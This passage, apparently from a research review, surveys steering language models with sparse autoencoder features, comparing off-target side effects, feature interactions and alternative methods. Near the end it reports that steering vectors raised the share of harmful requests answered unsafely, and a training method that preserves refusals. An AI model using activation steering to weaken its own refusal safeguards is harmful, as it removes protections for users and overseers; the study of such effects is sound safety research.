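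Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe this as a switch from one voice to another, but at −200 all the answers used "we" and 61% still contained a disclaimer, so most had both. The numbers for "we" also fit a straight line in log-odds. Going from 0 to −100 raises the log-odds by about 4.6. Extending that line predicts 99.8% at −200 and 0.1% at +100. The change may therefore be an ordinary side effect that grows steadily with steering strength. This result is good evidence that the feature's label misses something important, but weaker evidence that the feature does different things at different strengths.

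A feature with the same label in Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model from Alibaba, is a better candidate. Disclaimers fell from 87.5% of answers without steering to 3.1% at −1000 and 0% at +1000, so the effect was not linear in steering strength. At +500, where the rate was 34.4%, the model began to describe itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". But the text was also deteriorating. Only 12 of the 96 answers had a reasonably varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word phrases, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The standard check for broken text, which detects problems such as the same word repeated many times in a row, flagged none of the 96.

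This makes it easy to mistake a breakdown in the model's output for a change in the feature's effect. For another Qwen feature, the share of answers with philosophical vocabulary rose slightly and then fell to 1.4% at the highest coefficient, where 89% of answers were word loops or nonsense.

To find more examples, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used 12,000 completions to screen the 50 Qwen features that best distinguished the model's introspective style. They looked for features whose typical words became much rarer while the text stayed coherent. The screen flagged one feature, but the text that counted as coherent was mostly words and punctuation separated by commas. A second screen, for any large shift in vocabulary, also found no convincing new case.

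These null results are weak evidence of how common such switches are. The first screen could not have caught even the disclaimer feature, because that feature's typical words became more common at +500. In Qwen, steering strongly enough to change the style usually also made the text repetitive. Gemma and Llama stayed fluent at strengths that changed their style, but nobody has run the screen on them.

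### Suppressing three features together

In the same study, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested whether suppressing features together has effects that suppressing each one alone does not. They chose three Qwen features, for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder about the cosmos. When they suppressed any one of them with a coefficient of −500, the model could still do unrelated tasks, such as writing a recipe. When they suppressed all three at −500, the model sometimes kept the layout of an answer but filled it with invented codes. One recipe was titled "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" and listed its main ingredient as "Tomato Vc. 100+".

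Three pushes combined are longer than one, so a fair comparison needs other pushes of about the same total length. The table compares four kinds of push on the same six prompts.

| What they steered | Placeholder text | Flagged as broken text |
|---|---|---|
| The three features, −500 each | 7 of 72 | 4.2% |
| The philosophy feature alone, −1000 | 1 of 90 | 4.4% |
| 50 random directions, −1000 | 6 of 2,400 | 8.5% |
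| Five other sets of three features, −500 each | 0 of 360 | 8.3% to 54.2% |

The mix of prompts doesn't explain the large difference from random directions. On the recipe prompt alone, suppressing the three features produced placeholders in 4 of 12 completions, compared with 2 of 400 for random directions. The other triples had similar overlaps between their directions and also fired on ordinary tasks, so suppressing three active features doesn't always cause the failure.

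But the three features did not do more damage overall. The standard check flagged more text as broken from the other triples and the random directions. The placeholder check detects codes in capitals and "Vc." followed by a number. Both appeared in the three features' output, so the check is good at detecting their particular kind of failure but is a poor measure of damage in general.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from combining the features. The philosophy feature alone, at matched length, produced placeholders in 1.1% of completions, against 9.7% for all three, but the confidence intervals overlap slightly. In Gemma, amplifying three features together broke 58.3% of answers to ordinary tasks, compared with 1.7% for random directions of the same length, but one of those features alone broke 38.9% with a push only 16% longer. In Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing three features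 broke 20.8% of answers and suppressing one at a similar total length broke 12.5%, but with 24 answers each, this is too little data to establish a difference. The study gives much stronger evidence that the direction of a push matters than that features interact.

### Steering outside the normal range

A common objection to all such experiments is that steering produces activations that never occur in the model's normal operation. The later layers learned to process ordinary activations and may respond to unusual ones in arbitrary ways. If so, off-target effects could reflect the steering intervention more than the feature itself.

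The concern applies to much ordinary steering. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) observes that a steering vector must often be at least as long as the activation to have the desired effect. In the Qwen test with three features, the steered activations were on average 1.5 times their normal length. *Why Steering Works* (2026) includes this concern in its model of steering, which assumes that activations lie near a region learned in training and that the language model's abilities decline as steering moves them away from it. The paper does not set out to prove this assumption.

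The path an activation takes during steering can matter as well as how far it moves. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) studied questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. If the days lie on a circle, a straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the middle, where there are no natural activations. Steering along straight lines gave outputs unlike the model's normal ones, while following the curve kept them more natural. Adding a decoder direction always moves the activation in a straight line, so it could also make outputs less natural, even at modest strength.

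The damage must depend on the direction of the push, which answers one version of the objection, that any push of that size would do the same damage. In Qwen, random directions of matched length changed the activations' length and their angle to the originals almost exactly as much as the three features did, but they rarely produced placeholders. In Llama, suppressing one or three features broke some answers to ordinary tasks, while random directions of similar length broke none.

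However, *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) argues that changing activations disrupts a model much more along some directions than others, so two pushes of equal length can have very unequal effects. If natural activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another, a push of 20 moves them two standard deviations along the first and 20 along the second. The later layers may also be much more sensitive to some directions. A random direction is spread thinly over thousands of dimensions, many of which those layers may hardly use, whereas a feature's direction probably lies along dimensions they do use.

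The control also can't show that a feature would have the same side effects at a normal strength, because all the pushes in the Qwen comparison took the activations well outside their usual range. Feature directions may cause one kind of failure there and random directions another, even if the features would be perfectly selective within the range. And the outcome was broken or placeholder text, so the control doesn't show whether random directions would shift concepts such as tense and sentiment as much as features do.

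A more direct test is to bring the steered activation back into the normal range and check whether the problem disappears. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* does this with a diffusion model, a type of network used in many image generators, trained on a language model's activations. The method adds some noise to the steered activation and then removes it, which should restore a natural activation while keeping most of the intended change. This improved the trade-off between concept strength and fluency when steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with SAE features. The result supports the objection as an explanation for lost fluency. Testing whether it also explains off-target concepts would require a steering matrix before and after the correction.

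The objection can't explain every off-target effect, since RAVEL finds some even at ordinary strengths. In Gemma, the "we" voice appeared in 86% of answers at a coefficient of −100, which is about 13% of the average length of an activation, and the text stayed fluent. Even this push may not be natural, because subtracting more of a direction than the activation contains leaves a negative amount, which the SAE never uses.

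### Why did pairs add up in the template experiments?

In the template experiments of Mueller and colleagues, the effects of pairs of features were almost perfectly additive. This is compatible with the finding that features can have unexpected effects in combination, which comes from studies that differ from theirs in several ways.

The most important difference is the outcome each study measured. Mueller and colleagues measured log-odds with a linear probe on the last layer, which makes effects more likely to look additive. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen counted failures in generated text, where every odd word becomes part of the input for the next one. Counting failures can also make additive effects look like an interaction. Suppose placeholder text has a probability of 0.03%, and suppressing any one of three features raises its log-odds by 2. Each feature alone then raises the probability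 to 0.2%, so the text would usually not appear in 72 completions. All three together raise it to about 11%, even though their effects on the log-odds add up exactly.

Steering strength may matter too, but the two studies measured it on different scales, so we can't tell which steered more strongly. Mueller and colleagues set features to between 0.1 and 5 times their maximum activation, while Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen fixed the length of the steering vector. The models and texts also differed, since the placeholder text came from a Qwen chat model answering questions.

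In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) took the 16 most active features for each prompt, removed many different subsets of them and measured a behaviour, such as the language model's preference for the correct verb form. They then fitted a simple model that adds up a fixed effect for each feature. Across 18 combinations of language model and behaviour, its predictions for new subsets had an average rank correlation of 0.98 with the measured results. Much of what features do at ordinary strengths is therefore close to additive.

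Removing only half of each feature's contribution brought the effects closer to additive in eight of nine settings, as the approximation predicts. Halving two pushes halves their separate effects but quarters their interaction, which is proportional to $c_1 c_2$. The interaction's share of the variance should therefore fall to about a quarter of its earlier value.

Effects were much less additive when many features were steered at once. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering features for Llama-3.1-8B, steered with 1,024 different combinations and measured the overall response to 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The sum of the separate effects explained only 36% of the variance, compared with at least 98% for the pairs in the template experiments. Including an interaction for every pair raised this to 61%. Some of the remaining 39% may be fitting error, since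 the model with interactions estimates 137 numbers from 512 combinations, but some probably comes from interactions among three or more features.

The number of features could explain part of this gap. Two features form one pair and eight form 28, so interactions too small to notice in a single pair can add up to a large effect. Separate tests may be enough to predict the result of steering with two features at moderate strength, but with a dozen it would be safer to test the combination itself.

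## Are other ways of steering more selective?

Nearly all the off-target effects described so far came from steering with SAE features. If other ways of steering have side effects just as large, the SAE isn't the main culprit. It has four main rivals:

- A difference-in-means vector is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it.
- A probe direction consists of the weights of a linear classifier that detects the concept.
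- A trained steering vector starts as arbitrary numbers, and training adjusts them until adding the vector makes the model likely to write about the concept.
- Prompting means asking for the concept in words.

None of these is selective by design. Suppose the past tense adds $(1, 0)$ to an activation and formality adds $(1, 1)$, at a strength that varies from text to text. A probe that computes $x_1 - x_2$ detects the past tense perfectly, because formality cancels out. But the probe's direction, $(1, -1)$, equals $2 \times (1, 0) - (1, 1)$, so steering with it adds two units of past tense and removes one unit of formality. A difference-in-means vector gives exactly $(1, 0)$, but only if the two sets of texts are equally formal. If the past-tense texts are more formal by half a unit on average, the vector is $(1.5, 0.5)$ and steering with it adds formality too.

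### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers of each. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the automatic labels of public SAE features. They gave the methods that need examples 72 texts with each concept and 72 without it. For each concept, they tried 14 steering strengths, chose the one that worked best on five instructions and scored the method on five others. The steering rating, out of 2, combines fluency, relevance to the instruction and presence of the concept.

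The table shows averages over the four layers. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering rating |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
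| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that detects the concept best | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Trained steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |

SAE features ranked in the lower half of the methods compared, ahead of two others. Their average rating was very low, at 0.165. A reply is rated 0 if it scores zero on any of the three criteria, and at least 1 otherwise, so at most one reply in six can have scored above zero on all three.

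The gap between detecting a concept and controlling it is clearly not unique to SAEs. Probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. Choosing SAE features that were better detectors raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. Stronger steering also made replies less relevant with every method.

But AxBench doesn't test off-target concepts, so its results don't show which method is most selective. Its training examples could even create off-target effects. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote the texts with the concept, while Gemma wrote the texts without it. A difference-in-means vector from these texts contains the concept plus whatever distinguishes GPT-4o-mini's writing from Gemma's. If steering with it also made Gemma sound like GPT-4o-mini, the rating would not drop.

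### Was AxBench unfair to SAEs?

Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor result to the labels, which tend to describe single words and miss broader ideas. The SAEs for Gemma-2-2B were also trained on the base model, while the benchmark steered the chat version. Jørgensen and Hansen, whose carefully chosen features came close to LoRA's rating, still describe feature steering as "*controlled* damage" to the model and doubt that it can match prompting.

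Prompting worked better than feature steering in an attempt to recreate Golden Gate Claude with an Eiffel Tower feature in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the feature's direction at the best strength gave an AxBench-style rating of 0.44, compared with 1.67 for telling the model to mention the tower. Only a narrow range of strengths was useful, around half the usual length of an activation. At lower strengths the model rarely mentioned the tower, and at much higher strengths it wrote "E E E E E". Setting the feature to a fixed value worked better than adding its direction, and penalising repeated words improved fluency. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features at once was barely better than steering one.

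The 0.44 is higher than AxBench's 0.165, but it comes from one hand-picked concept with a different model and judge. These results suggest that AxBench underestimated how well SAE features can introduce a concept, but they don't show what else changes in the output when the model mentions the tower.

### Eleven side effects

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) is the broadest comparison of side effects. It tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models, using layer 20 for methods that steer at a single layer. The concepts came from AxBench, but the training examples were new and written in matched pairs. One model answered each instruction twice, once with the concept and once without, so differences between the two answers can't come from having different writers.

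They measured the intended effect as the judge's score for the presence of the concept. The eleven side effects are changes in:

- fluency and relevance to the instruction;
- accuracy on tests of knowledge (MMLU), language understanding, mathematics, following exact instructions, and common misconceptions;
- two measures of social bias;
- the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer, and the share of harmless ones that the model refuses.

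They divided each change by the range of its scale, counted harm as positive and improvement as negative, and averaged the eleven results. A composite score of 0.10 therefore means an average loss of ten percentage points.

The composite score measures harm rather than selectivity. If steering makes a model refuse more of everything, unsafe answers might fall by 20 points while refusals of harmless requests rise by 20. These changes would cancel out, leaving the score the same despite a large off-target effect. The list also contains no concepts like tense or sentiment.

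With nearly every method, steering harder increased both the intended effect and the composite harm. The strongest method overall was A-PSR, which is trained to imitate the effect of a prompt by adding a direction at every layer and adjusting its strength from token to token. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points out of 2 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with composite harm of 0.11 and 0.12. No activation method produced more of the concept than a well-written prompt without also doing more harm.

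Prompting doesn't beat every other method on both counts either, since A-PSR reached concept scores that the prompt did not. The finding that no method beat the prompt on both counts is fairly robust to the choice of weights. When Yang and colleagues reweighted the eleven measures at random a million times, it held in more than 99.8% of cases. When they put most of the weight on a few measures, it held in 89% of cases for the smaller model and 92% for the larger, so someone who cares about only one or two side effects may have a better option than prompting.

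### What each method costs

The table compares SAE features with other steering methods on 50 concepts. The first three columns of numbers are for Gemma-2-9B, in points out of 2. The last two, calculated from the published results, divide the combined loss of relevance and fluency by the concept gain. This gives a rough estimate of the damage per point of intended effect.

| Method | Concept gain | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Loss per point, 9B | Loss per point, 2B |
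|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| One fixed prompt for all concepts | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| A-PSR, all layers | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| The same method, one layer | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 1.24 |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 1.13 | 1.67 |
| Probe | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 1.32 | 2.15 |
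| SAE feature | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 2.69 | 1.77 |
| Trained steering vector | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 4.94 | 1.26 |

On the smaller model, SAE features caused about as many side effects per point gained as difference-in-means vectors did, and fewer than probes did. On the larger model, they caused more than twice as many as difference-in-means vectors. Trained steering vectors were fairly good on one model and the worst method on the other, so a ranking from one model may not hold for another.

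The ratios are imprecise where the concept gain is small. Each method ran at the strength that gave it the best overall rating, so the methods were not compared at equal gains. The SAE features were chosen because their labels match the concepts, without checking that they influence the output. Features that passed such a check would probably do better, as they did on AxBench.

Still, the single-layer methods trained to produce the concept are a useful comparison because they steer at the same layer as the SAE. On Gemma-2-9B, the single-layer version of A-PSR got six times the concept gain of the SAE features with slightly less total damage. Much better steering is therefore possible at this layer than a typical SAE feature achieves. Some of A-PSR's advantage may come from varying the steering strength between tokens, which could also be done with an SAE feature.

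For most methods, the side effects were worse in languages other than English. When Yang and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the concept gain usually changed little, but the loss of relevance roughly doubled for both SAE features (from 0.15 to 0.31) and difference-in-means vectors (from 0.27 to 0.61). Difference-in-means vectors don't use an SAE, so the SAE is evidently not why side effects depend on context.

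### Reversing the direction

Weak steering sometimes improved scores that it was not meant to affect. To examine this, Yang and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B in the opposite direction and measured its performance on MMLU. Some of the accidental gains disappeared and others became losses. They conclude that the side effects depend on the particular direction and do not come from disturbing the model in general, which is consistent with the added concept being entangled with the ability being tested.

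The straight-line approximation explains why this is a useful test. Along a straight line, reversing the push reverses every effect, whereas a general disturbance should do about the same thing both ways. If $\Delta(c)$ is the change in accuracy from a push of strength $c$, we can separate the two parts:

$$\text{directional part} = \frac{\Delta(c) - \Delta(-c)}{2}, \qquad \text{common part} = \frac{\Delta(c) + \Delta(-c)}{2}$$

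If a push raises the score by 2 points and the reverse push lowers it by 2, the directional part of the effect is 2 and the common part is 0. If the reverse push has no effect, each part is 1. A gain that becomes a loss when the push is reversed is therefore better evidence of entanglement than a gain that only disappears.

Entanglement with a direction need not mean entanglement with knowledge. MMLU is multiple choice, and O'Brien and colleagues found that steering can make a model favour one answer letter. A push that happened to correct such a bias would raise accuracy, and its reverse would lower it. The test also covers only one benchmark and one small model. But it used several steering methods, so it is modest evidence that directional side effects are not confined to SAEs. (The earlier comparisons with random directions of matched size also found that the direction matters, though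 for broken text and at much greater strengths.)

### SAEs with random parts

Another way to isolate the SAE's contribution is to limit what it can learn. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs with a random encoder, as well as the ones with random or slightly adjustable decoder directions. Their main result is that SAEs with random parts match fully trained ones on several standard tests, which might suggest that the learned directions add very little.

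Using random decoder directions hardly affected detection. With the single best feature for each concept, a classifier was 72% accurate using a trained SAE and 69% accurate using one with a random decoder. A small difference is to be expected, because the encoder was still trained and detection doesn't use the decoder. With the encoder fixed instead of the decoder, accuracy was 64%.

Editing facts with RAVEL does use the decoder. SAEs with adjustable directions matched trained ones, but those with completely random directions averaged 0.56 over three training runs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, little better than the 0.5 for doing nothing. At layer 19, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, about the same as doing nothing, so the tie is little evidence about the value of training.

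The match with adjustable directions is weaker evidence against training because these directions can still learn a lot. Their remaining random part may be mostly harmless if the later layers barely respond to it.

Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". That seems right. For steering, the critique is also narrower than the headline suggests, because fully random directions did clearly worse on the one test that edits the model. The researchers did not steer with single features, so we don't know whether a trained feature is more selective than one from a partly random SAE.

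Their experiments with artificial data show that SAEs can miss rare concepts. When some concepts were much rarer than others, three of the four kinds of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all for common concepts, while still explaining 71% of the variance. Someone who wants to steer towards a rare concept may therefore find no good feature for it. A difference-in-means vector avoids this problem because it needs only examples of the concept.

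### How much of the problem is specific to SAEs?

The loss of fluency and ability is mostly a general problem with steering by changing activations, since every such method has it to some degree and SAE features are not consistently the worst. The weak intended effect is more specific to SAEs, or at least to how people choose features from them, because other directions at the same layer do several times better.

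There is much less evidence about off-target concepts. On RAVEL, a supervised method was more reliable than SAEs at changing one fact about a city without changing the others, so some of the spillover in that test comes from the SAE. But even prompting isn't perfectly selective. When Anthropic told Claude to oppose abortion, its answers on immigration shifted too. The methods that learn from examples of one concept are not penalised for changing others, so their larger intended effects may come with larger off-target effects.

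Nobody seems to have published selectivity and independence scores for several methods on the same concepts. The test suggested earlier for tense, which compares an SAE feature with a natural direction, could be extended to include probe directions and trained vectors, and to cover all 11 concept values in the template sentences. Each method would then have its own steering matrix. With prompting, a probe might respond to the words "past tense" in the instruction, so it would be safer to label the generated text for all four concepts, and to do the same for the other methods.

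## Can features be chosen or trained to steer more selectively?

Several methods try to make features steer better, and most target a particular suspected cause of off-target effects. If such a method works, that is some evidence that the suspected cause is real, although the method can also work for other reasons. Simply selecting features has had limited success. Choosing them by their effect on the output made steering stronger but not more selective, and Duan's screening improved both of its measures in only one of four models. Other methods combine features, calculate new directions or retrain the dictionary.

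### Steering similar features together

If an SAE has split a concept across several features, steering with all of them should have a larger effect than steering with one. Many methods steer with a hundred features or more. They score each feature by how differently it fires on texts with and without the target behaviour, and use the features with the highest scores. But features that share a concept can have very different scores, so this selection can miss some of them. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* therefore keeps some high-scoring features and replaces the rest with features whose decoder directions are similar to those it kept. An added feature with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to its high-scoring neighbour gets half its usual strength.

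The researchers tried this on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B, with four ways of scoring features and three tasks: writing more positively, avoiding toxic language, and answering from the text in the prompt when it contradicts what the model has memorised. Success rates rose in all 24 comparisons, by 0.02 to 4.5 points (1.4 on average). In a separate test on toxic language, using random features instead of similar ones lowered the success rate by 2 to 6 points, so the similarity seems to matter.

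Fluency hardly changed, but the researchers did not measure effects on other concepts, which some of the added features could well have influenced. For the toxicity task, the method paired a feature for differing perspectives in relationships with one for programming errors. Their cosine similarity was 0.44, while a feature for anger and one for profanity, which look much more like parts of one concept, had a similarity of only 0.20.

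The method needs examples with and without the target behaviour, but no other labels. Its small gains are modest evidence that splitting weakens steering, but no evidence that it causes spillover.

### Learning what each push does

A clean decoder direction can still have many effects in later layers. One response is to measure what different pushes do and then look for one with the right effects. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy did this in 2024 with SAE-targeted steering, which works roughly as follows:

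1. Steer the model with many different vectors and record how the SAE's features change.
2. Fit a linear model, $\Delta f \approx M v$, that predicts the change in every feature from the steering vector $v$.
3. Use $M$ to construct a vector that should raise the chosen feature and change the others as little as possible.

The push $(1, -0.5)$ in the earlier two-concept example moves only the first concept. In a real model, an activation has a few thousand dimensions while the SAE may have tens of thousands of features, so generally no single vector can move one feature and leave all the others unchanged, and the result has to be a compromise.

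Once $M$ is known, it works for any feature, so you don't need labelled texts for a new target. But the method controls features, and a feature may mix concepts. If one feature combines animals with dogs, a vector that changes only that feature still affects both concepts.

Most later methods start from labelled examples instead. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) find the features that best separate texts with a concept from texts without it. They multiply those features' activations by 10 to 100, decode the result, and compute a difference-in-means vector or a probe from the new activations. On six concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the success rate by 2 to 16 percentage points. With 50 prompts per concept, a 2-point gain is one additional success. They also measured whether the text stayed on topic,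 but not whether other concepts changed.

### Matching the statistics of a target text

A more recent design comes from Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*. It describes a set of texts by how often each SAE feature fires on it. If feature $i$ fires with probability $p_i$ on the texts to be steered and $q_i$ on the target texts, the gap between them is

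$$j_i = H\!\left(\frac{p_i + q_i}{2}\right) - \frac{1}{2}H(p_i) - \frac{1}{2}H(q_i)$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $p$. This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much one look at the feature reveals about which set a text came from. For probabilities of 10% and 50%, it is about 0.15 bits. For equal probabilities, it is 0.

The next step is to predict how a vector $v$ would change the firing probabilities:

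$$\Delta p_i \approx \beta\,p_i(1 - p_i)\,(W_{\text{enc}}\,v)_i$$

Here $\beta$ is a constant. Because of the factor $p_i(1-p_i)$, a feature that fires half the time is about 25 times as easy to shift as one that fires 1% of the time. The algorithm builds the steering vector by repeatedly adding the feature that most reduces the total gap. It rejects candidates that would move the activations too far from general text.

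The formula includes every feature in the dictionary, so it accounts for overlap between features at the steered layer. Unlike SAE-targeted steering, it doesn't model the later layers.

Morise tested the method by steering models to ask one of seven kinds of question about a topic, such as questions about causes or alternatives. A judge model classified each question. In Gemma-2-9B, steering at layer 20 produced the right kind of question 86.5% of the time, averaged over the seven kinds, compared with 85.8% for the feature selection of Zhao and colleagues. At layer 31, the averages were 94.6% and 88.4%, but about three quarters of that difference came from questions about scope. Asking for the right kind in the prompt gave 82%. The steering results are the best over many strengths and, for Morise's method, also over two limits on how far it moved the activations.

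The judge had to pick one kind of question, so the test can detect a shift to the wrong kind but not other changes, such as in sentiment. The method also needs a lot of data. Language models wrote and filtered 10,000 to 16,000 examples for each kind of question, and no test covered a kind without examples.

In a second experiment, more relevant to the later layers, Morise pushed the activation of a single token at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B and compared the features at four later layers with those for the target texts. The steering strength that brought the features closest to the target was similar at all four layers, so the later layers seem to have passed on the intended shift without much distortion. But this comparison adds up all the features, so it could easily miss a change in one unrelated concept.

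### Learning from differences

The sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), which learns from differences between activations, is a remedy for dictionary features that mix concepts. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, each SSAE feature must match exactly one concept, although the order and scale of the features remain undetermined. Researchers call such a method identifiable.

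Suppose each activation is a sum of concept directions. If two texts differ only in tense and sentiment, subtracting one activation from the other leaves $t\,a_1 + s\,a_2$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the directions for tense and sentiment, and $t$ and $s$ are the sizes of the changes. The SSAE has to reconstruct these differences perfectly with as few active features as possible.

To see why this can rule out mixed features, compare the correct dictionary, $a_1$ and $a_2$, with a mixed one, $a_1$ and $a_1 + a_2$. Both can reconstruct every difference, but they may need different numbers of features:

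| Change between the two texts | Correct dictionary | Mixed dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment only: $3a_2$ | 1 feature | 2 features: $3(a_1 + a_2) - 3a_1$ |
| Both, by different amounts: $2a_1 + 3a_2$ | 2 features | 2 features: $3(a_1 + a_2) - a_1$ |
| Both, by equal amounts: $3a_1 + 3a_2$ | 2 features | 1 feature: $3(a_1 + a_2)$ |

Pairs that differ only in sentiment favour the correct dictionary. If tense and sentiment always changed together, the SSAE would have no such pairs to learn from. If they also changed by equal amounts, its training would favour the mixed dictionary.

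The proof excludes these cases with its assumptions:

- Activations are a linear function of the concepts.
- The directions of the concepts that vary are linearly independent, so there can't be more such concepts than dimensions.
- For any two concepts, some pairs change the first but not the second, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously.
- The SSAE has exactly one feature per varying concept, and the limit on active features equals the true average number of changes.

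The concepts can be correlated, as long as they sometimes change separately. This is an advantage over an ordinary SAE, which has no such guarantee.

The experiments support the theory best where concepts are correlated. In one such test on Gemma-2-2B, the mean correlation coefficient between features and concepts was 0.90 for the SSAE, 0.50 to 0.58 for ordinary SAEs and 0.77 for a probe. Each pair in that test differed in only one concept, which makes learning much easier. On examples of refusal, the SSAE scored 0.62, compared with 0.61 for the best ordinary SAE and 0.90 for the probe.

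To test steering, Joshi and colleagues compared each steering vector with the difference between held-out texts that differed in one concept. The SSAE's vectors were generally closer in direction to that difference than the SAEs' vectors were. The SSAE's vector for switching from English to French, learned from words for occupations, also worked better than the SAEs' vectors on words for household objects, though this tested only whether the same concept carried over to new words.

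An SSAE is trained on pairs of texts, without concept labels. Joshi and colleagues used ready-made contrastive pairs in their experiments but suggest pairing texts at random in practice. Random pairs from varied text could differ in far more concepts than an activation has dimensions, which would break the second assumption. The language experiments also gave the SSAE as many features as the activation has dimensions, instead of one per concept. In a separate test, using more features than concepts substantially lowered the correlation with the concepts but improved steering. If accurate steering depended on identifying the concepts, steering should have become worse.

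In Mueller and colleagues' template experiments, SSAEs were less selective than Top-K SAEs in all four settings. This is some evidence, though not strong, against mixing in the dictionary as the main cause of spillover, because the proof's assumptions may not have held. Tense in the template sentences is either past or present, so it arguably changes in fixed steps rather than continuously.

### Reserving features for labelled concepts

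In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) use labels to decide which feature gets which concept. They first train an SAE in the usual way, then continue training with one reserved feature per concept and three extra losses:

- The alignment loss rewards the correct reserved feature for firing more strongly than the other reserved features.
- The decorrelation loss penalises correlations between reserved and ordinary features.
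- The value loss rewards a reserved feature if its activation helps to predict the answer to the question.

They tested this on a small GPT-2 model they had fine-tuned on invented biographies of 1,000 people. The six concepts were kinds of fact, such as birth date, university and employer. In a typical test, they asked the model where a person works and added the decoder direction of the university feature. The swap succeeded only if the model named that person's university.

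In the detailed results, 84.7% of swaps succeeded at the best layer and strength. The abstract gives 94.8% without explaining the difference. The swaps partly test selectivity, because the model has to change the kind of fact it gives while still answering about the same person. Of the 154 failures, 116 gave the right kind of fact but the wrong answer, such as another person's university. In those cases, steering changed the intended concept but apparently disturbed the model's recall.

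Yang and colleagues then left out one loss at a time. The table shows how often the correct reserved feature fired most strongly on questions with new wording, and how often swaps succeeded at each version's best strength.

| Training | Correct feature fired most | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| All three losses | 91.2% | 84.7% |
| Without alignment | 16.7% | 5.3% |
| Without decorrelation | 68.9% | 4.6% |
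| Without the value loss | 17.2% | 72.0% |

Guessing among six features would give 16.7%. Without decorrelation, the features were fairly good detectors but almost useless for steering. This is probably because the ordinary features also carried the concept, so the decoder had little need to store it in the reserved feature's direction. Without the value loss, the features detected no better than chance but could still steer, though only at 50 times the strength. These results are some of the clearest evidence that how well a feature detects a concept can differ from how well it steers.

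Steering also usually failed on questions that combine two facts, such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" The correct features always fired most strongly, but only 7.9% of swaps succeeded, compared with at most 2.7% for an ordinary SAE. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model spreads this computation over many token positions, while steering changes only one.

AlignSAE needs a concept label and an answer for every training example. It was tested on new wordings but not on unlabeled concepts. With 91 concepts, the correct feature still fired most strongly on 75.7% of new examples, but Yang and colleagues report no swaps for that version. They also found that steering did not reduce fluency, but a judge rated the fine-tuned model's fluency at only 2 out of 5 before any steering, so it had little room to fall.

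### Training on behaviour to preserve

The methods so far do not include an unrelated behaviour in the training objective. Supervised transcoder replacement, from Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, does. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Yu and colleagues replace one MLP with a transcoder and train it together with a temporary steering vector, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The training has three goals:

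- With steering on, the model should show the target behaviour.
- With steering on, its predictions on a protected set of requests should match those of the original, unsteered model.
- With steering off, its predictions should match the original model's on every kind of text in the training data.

They then discard the temporary vector, freeze the transcoder and fit a new steering vector with an ordinary method that doesn't require information about the protected behaviour.

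The table shows results for a steering vector trained only on the target, a preference for answers that accept correction or modification by humans. The protected behaviour was refusing harmful requests. These requests came from three datasets that Yu and colleagues had kept out of training.

| Model | Target preference: unsteered, steered | Harmful requests that succeeded: unsteered, steered |
|---|---|---|
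| Gemma-3-4B, original | 77.1%, 79.7% | 11.4%, 42.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B, replacement | 78.5%, 79.6% | 10.9%, 14.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B, original | 73.2%, 82.0% | 10.9%, 35.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B, replacement | 78.2%, 84.1% | 11.1%, 12.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 76.7%, 74.1% | 17.2%, 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, replacement | 79.3%, 84.7% | 16.3%, 15.4% |

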